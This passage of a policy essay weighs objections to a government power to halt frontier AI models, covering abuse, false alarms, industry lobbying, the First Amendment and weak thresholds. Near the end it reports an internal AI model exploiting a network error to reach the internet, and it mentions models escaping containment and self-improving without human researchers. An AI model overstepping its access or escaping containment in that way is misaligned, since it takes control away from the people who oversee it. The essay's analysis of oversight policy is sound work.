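The people who ran a test are the most likely to know that it was weak. If the law protects them when they speak up, a company that wants to sandbag risks being exposed by its own staff. Protection also means that a smaller fine can deter just as well. If whistleblowers raised the chance of exposure from one in four to one in two, the fine needed in the example would fall from $8 billion to $4 billion.

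SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The main weakness is that the law defines covered employees narrowly, and an engineer outside the safety team may be the one who notices that the testers received a weaker model.

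The EU's protection for whistleblowers is broader. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches, and that directive also covers contractors, former employees and job applicants. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove it acted for some other reason. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may do little for an employee in San Francisco, where much of the testing happens.

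The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection, although the sponsors' earlier discussion draft did. An employee could use the bill's confidential channel for incident reports, which is open to the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them afterwards. The bill's override of state laws concerns disclosures by developers rather than by their staff, so SB 53's protection for reporting a danger would probably survive. Its protection for reporting a breach of SB 53 would be less useful if the federal law made California's disclosure duties unenforceable. Congress could solve both problems by protecting anyone who works for a frontier developer, in any state, and reports a danger or a concealed test result to the Commerce Department.

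## What are the strongest objections to a power to halt?

A power to halt could do harm even if every developer reported its test results honestly. Some critics expect officials to use it against companies they dislike, or to stop harmless models by mistake while foreign rivals continue. Others want much tighter control of AI and think the proposed powers would rarely apply to the dangers they worry about. None of these objections is a good reason to have no such power, but the risk of political abuse and the weakness of the proposed powers are both serious problems with the current bills.

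### Punishing enemies and favoring friends

In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner imagined how an administration could abuse its control over releases. It could give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a new model before an election. It could block one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It could also secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, but when the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June, the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with the company since February.

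Conner was describing a system that officials had built without a statute, and he accepts that Congress may need to pass one to replace it. His version would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily if it disclosed the restriction and the company could go to court. These conditions would apply whatever legal authority officials relied on. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is weaker on this point because its limits depend on why officials acted, so officials can avoid them by giving another reason.

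The best reply to the fear that officials would abuse a power to halt is that they already have ways to stop a model, and they would keep them even if legislators rejected a new statute.

Conner also suggests that Congress might override a halt, but this would be hard. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. A halt that expired unless Congress extended it would avoid this problem, but if Congress deadlocked, a dangerous model might then return to the market.

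Even a careful statute wouldn't prevent all abuse. An official may get what they want just by threatening a halt, which leaves no order for a court to review. Officials can also favor a company by not halting its dangerous model. American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, so a halted company could complain of unequal treatment but probably couldn't force the government to halt its rival. Running the same tests on every frontier model and publishing a decision on each flagged one would at least make favoritism easier to spot. Amodei would limit the power to four named risks, which would make it harder to use in political disputes.

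The objection is strong against a power with wide discretion, but much weaker against a narrow one with quick court review, which would probably leave officials less room for abuse than they had in June.

### False alarms and the cost of delay

Catastrophes are rare, so most alarms will be false. In the invented example about testing and halting, a regulator that halted every flagged model would stop about 50 harmless models for every 4 dangerous ones. Even Amodei, who wants government to be able to block releases, accepts that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic tradeoffs.

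Officials also have reason to err on the side of stopping things, because the public blames them for disasters they allow but seldom notices benefits they delay. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly because the rules assume that drug candidates often don't work or aren't safe.

Delaying a model's deployment can lead to deaths that nobody counts. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a model speeds up work on a treatment by 2%, and the treatment will eventually save 100,000 lives a year. Losing the model for 45 days would delay the treatment by about a day, leading to roughly 250 deaths, five times the casualty threshold in the US bills.

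The 250 lives lost to a halt must be weighed against the risk of leaving the model in use. If a flagged model has a 7.4% chance of killing 10,000 people, the expected toll is 740 deaths, and halting it is still right. At a 2% chance, the expected toll is 200, and halting it would lead to more deaths than it prevents. The calculation also assumes that researchers have no substitute. If an older model gave them 90% of the benefit, the halt would lead to about 25 deaths instead of 250. The loss from a halt is therefore largest when the model is far better than any alternative, which is also when it is most likely to have dangerous new abilities.

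A stronger objection is that a halt can hurt cyber defenders. The June order cut off the partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix security flaws. If rival models can find the same flaws, a halt deprives defenders of a tool without stopping attackers, who can use those models instead. Officials could avoid much of this damage with a narrow order that let vetted security teams keep their access, as section 8 would allow.

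A regulator could also hold each flagged model only long enough to test it again. Suppose this short hold costs $0.4 billion, instead of the $2 billion for a full halt, and the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's. The table uses the other numbers from the earlier example.

| Policy, per 1,000 releases | Harmless models halted in full | Dangerous models released | Average cost per release |
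|---|---|---|---|
| Halt every flagged model | about 50 | 1 | about $0.21 billion |
| Retest with an equally good test | about 2.5 | 1.8 | about $0.21 billion |
| Retest with a test that catches 95% | about 2.5 | 1.2 | about $0.15 billion |

An equally good second test spares nearly all the harmless models, but the cost stays the same because the regulator also releases almost one additional dangerous model, at $100 billion each. A retest is worthwhile only if it is better than the first test at catching dangers. The gain would also shrink if both tests made the same errors, as they might if the same people designed them.

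False alarms are therefore a good reason to keep orders short and narrow and to fund better tests, but they don't justify ignoring a warning, since in this example the loss from a false alarm is 2% of the loss from a missed disaster.

### Companies that write their own rules

Another objection is that the companies a power to halt would govern could shape its rules, because they know the most about the technology and have lobbyists. Terry (2026) makes a version of this complaint from the right in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writing in National Review that Amodei had asked the federal government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company, and that they had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Lorica (2026), who is cautious about new regulation, thinks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that AI laboratories shouldn't write their own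 rules, although regulators will need their technical advice.

The biggest dispute of this kind began on 16 October, when Politico published the confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Most of the anger came from people who want strict regulation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that critics thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

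Hashim (2026) set out the main complaints about Anthropic's draft bill in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The draft had no licensing or standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. A federal judge would have had to decide every question before any halt, "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider how a halt might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

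The draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and it did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, though, including better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's June framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. In the reply, quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he agreed that the bar for a halt "can't be so high that the power never gets used", but thought that such a substantial power needed protection against abuse. He compared the court process with existing rules on urgent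 workplace and chemical hazards.

Mowshowitz rejects Cimino's analogy to workplace safety law because a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He would have officials take the model down first and argue afterwards. He adds that even workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without notifying the employer, which further weakens the analogy.

By December Anthropic had made further concessions. In a post that 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translated into Chinese, Amodei admitted that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that the text overrode state laws too broadly. He promised that Anthropic would support federal rules that mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed.

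The draft looks much more like the work of a company that had just lost two products because of an official's letter and wanted to prevent a repeat than the work of one trying to burden its smaller rivals. Hashim and Mowshowitz both read it roughly this way. That motive explains why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide, but not why evaluators should certify themselves, since self-certification would not protect a company from a vindictive official.

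The episode supports the objection, but it also suggests a remedy. Experts found the draft's weaknesses within days of reading it, and the company then agreed to change some of them. If Congress published every draft developers gave it, critics wouldn't have to rely on leaks.

Industry influence is harder to remove from the evaluations. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies and got top grades for many bad mortgage securities. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organization with independent standards. The FRONTIER Act would move toward that model by licensing verifiers, although developers would still choose which one to hire.

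### Rivals abroad and weights that nobody can recall

If the United States halts a model, a developer in China can keep working. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of foreign competition. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants American companies to slow down, while the United States keeps its export controls and seeks a safety agreement with China.

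Halting one model is a much smaller step than a pause. If officials suspended a public release for 45 days, the developer would lose customers and revenue, but it could keep training other models and its American competitors could keep selling theirs, so the country's technical lead would barely change. An order against internal use could do more damage to that lead, because companies use their best models to build the next ones. Section 8 would add to the damage because it would normally extend the order to successors trained largely on the halted model's outputs.

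A halt may also drive away an American company's foreign customers. Mowshowitz favors quick halts but thinks the June order permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. A hospital in Germany that could lose its model overnight has a reason to buy a weaker one from another supplier. Published criteria and advance notice would reassure such customers somewhat, but any credible power to halt will worry them.

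Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws a different conclusion from competition with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. A power to halt individual models would do little to carry out that plan, although a government that had already used such a power might find it easier to convince China that it was serious.

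Without an agreement, a halt gains roughly as much time as it takes another developer, one the order doesn't cover, to offer a similar model. Six months would give banks and hospitals time to fix their software, but two weeks would hardly help them.

Open weights are a more serious problem for a power to halt. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them, so officials can only act before publication. Congress could require developers to file their test results some weeks before publishing weights, and let publication go ahead unless an official objected. This waiting period would be closer to the FDA's rule for drug trials than to full licensing.

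A Chinese developer could ignore the waiting period. American officials might be able to stop US companies from hosting its model, but anyone with a copy and enough computing power could still run it. Any national law would have this limit, which is a reason to prepare defenses against models that nobody can withdraw. But it is a poor reason to leave a dangerous American model on sale when its developer controls every copy.

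### Free speech and forced disclosure

The First Amendment limits what the US government can make a company publish or stop it from publishing. A successful lawsuit could therefore remove the disclosure duties, the power to halt, or both.

American courts apply several tests to laws that compel speech. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio required lawyers who advertised this way to disclose that these clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because it covered "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the lawyer's services, was reasonably related to preventing deception, and was not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since applied the test to laws with other goals, such as public health.

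If *Zauderer* does not apply, the law must pass a stricter test. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts often use for commercial speech, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and the narrowest practical means, and most laws reviewed under it fail.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reviewed a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and misinformation. California defended the law as a transparency measure. The court held that the reports probably weren't commercial speech, because the law made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which it found the provisions would probably fail. California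 later settled and agreed not to enforce them.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which the Ninth Circuit decided the previous month, may be even more relevant to AI. The court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. It objected that the state was forcing companies to give their opinion on a contested risk and to reduce that risk by acting as censors.

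A developer could cite both decisions to challenge SB 53, since a safety framework contains opinions about how dangerous a model is and what precautions are adequate. California could reply that SB 53 concerns the developer's own product and physical harms such as mass casualties, while the earlier laws concerned which lawful speech people should see. California has the better argument, at least when a company must disclose facts such as which tests it ran and what the results were. A requirement to give an opinion on whether a remaining risk is acceptable is more vulnerable to challenge.

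The closest ruling on an AI transparency law concerns AB 2013, another California statute, which requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). xAI sued in December 2025. It made a free-speech claim and a Fifth Amendment trade-secrets claim (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In its motion, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap (Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

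In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. LawAI notes that he reviewed the law more strictly than courts have traditionally reviewed disclosure rules and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually prevail.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California argued there that the law advances an important interest in public transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A brief filed in July in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) urged the court to treat the summaries as commercial speech and apply *Zauderer*. A ruling for xAI on that point would put parts of SB 53 in danger too. If a court struck down its reporting duties, a regulator would need other evidence, such as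 the results of its own tests on the models.

### Is a halt a prior restraint?

US courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders forbidding speech in advance, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The same presumption could protect an AI model only if releasing the model is speech.

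Developers can point to *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government could not require its author to get an export license before publishing it. That requirement sounds much like the June order, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it. Developers could also argue that a chatbot produces text that its users have a right to receive.

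The government could answer that people use a model's weights to run a machine and don't read them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a different appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program for copying DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A halt aimed at a model's ability to break into power stations looks more like a product recall than censorship. But officials who suspended a model for its political answers would have great difficulty defending the order.

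The speech claim is probably strongest when a developer publishes weights with the research behind them. It is weaker for a hosted service, and weaker still for a training run or a model a company uses only internally.

Even a prior restraint can be lawful in an extreme case. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge's order was lawful.

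Section 8's procedure for halting a model may also be unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law because the censor could block a film without quickly going to court. The Court said the censor must start the case and bear the burden of proof, and that any restraint before a judge's decision must be brief. If these rules apply to AI models, section 8 is vulnerable because it allows a halt of up to 45 days before the usual court review, makes the developer sue, and requires the judge to defer to the official. ARI's proposal, which gives officials 72 hours to go to court, and Anthropic's draft would both be much easier to defend in court. Courts apply looser rules to restrictions unrelated to the content of speech, so section 8 might survive if judges saw a halt as an ordinary safety measure.

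Nobody can be confident how the Supreme Court would rule. But Congress could remove much of the legal risk by requiring officials to go before a judge within days, which would also protect companies from political abuse.

### A power that is too weak

Many of the people most worried about AI object that officials could almost never use the proposed powers. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported complaints that Anthropic's draft let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. Those complaints are unfair, because the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries determines when the government may halt a model and does not make smaller harms legal. Cimino noted that Anthropic had copied the threshold from California law, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it.

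A better criticism is that the threshold applies to a single incident. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate attacks that each cost $10 million, the total damage would be $10 billion, but no attack would come near the $1 billion threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face wouldn't have met it either.

The word "imminent" causes more trouble. An official may have strong evidence that a model is dangerous without knowing when anyone will misuse it. By the time a particular attack is clearly close, a halt may be too late. Mining law's test, which compares how soon harm could occur with how long a repair would take, would be more useful.

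Section 8 does not require the Secretary to act even when the evidence meets the threshold. A deadline for a reasoned decision would fix this.

Another difficulty is that the danger may not come from one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that a system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A model that was safe when tested might become dangerous after an engineer gives it better tools or much more time to think. A company might also combine several models, so halting one would achieve little. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate large developers as organizations, including how they guard against insiders who sabotage safety systems. A halt could similarly restrict an activity, such as running hacking agents with internet access, whichever model the company uses.

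The most serious objection is that a ban on release would not affect internal deployment. Lifland wants to pause AI research itself, most of which happens before the public sees a model. The reported Senate draft covers only releases. Section 8 also covers training and internal use, but it requires the same finding of imminent catastrophe, which is hard to make about a research model that has not yet harmed anyone.

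An incident in September illustrates the gap. Lorica reports that an internal OpenAI model exploited a network error to get limited internet access, and that the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for pausing. If it had not, the Secretary would have struggled to justify an order under section 8, because nothing in Lorica's account suggests that mass casualties or $1 billion in damage was close.

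Some people expect much faster progress inside companies soon. Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human researchers as early as next year. Amodei's November essay proposed speed limits to prevent this, and his December post described them as waiting periods. Lorica doubts that anyone can define self-improvement well enough to restrict it, since companies already use coding agents to improve their training software. A law would have to distinguish that ordinary work from a system that ran the whole research process.

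Stronger powers would make some of the other objections more serious. A lower threshold for using them would cause more false alarms and give a hostile official more opportunities to abuse them. Congress could limit this problem by matching the evidence it requires to the severity of the order. An official might need only a reasonable suspicion to make a company disconnect an escaped research model from the internet for a few days, but much stronger evidence to take a popular product away from its users.

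The lower threshold makes the most sense for models still inside the company. Disconnecting a research model delays the developer somewhat, but customers and patients lose nothing immediately, and the free-speech claim is weak. The Senate draft instead gives the government power over the public release and none over the research model.
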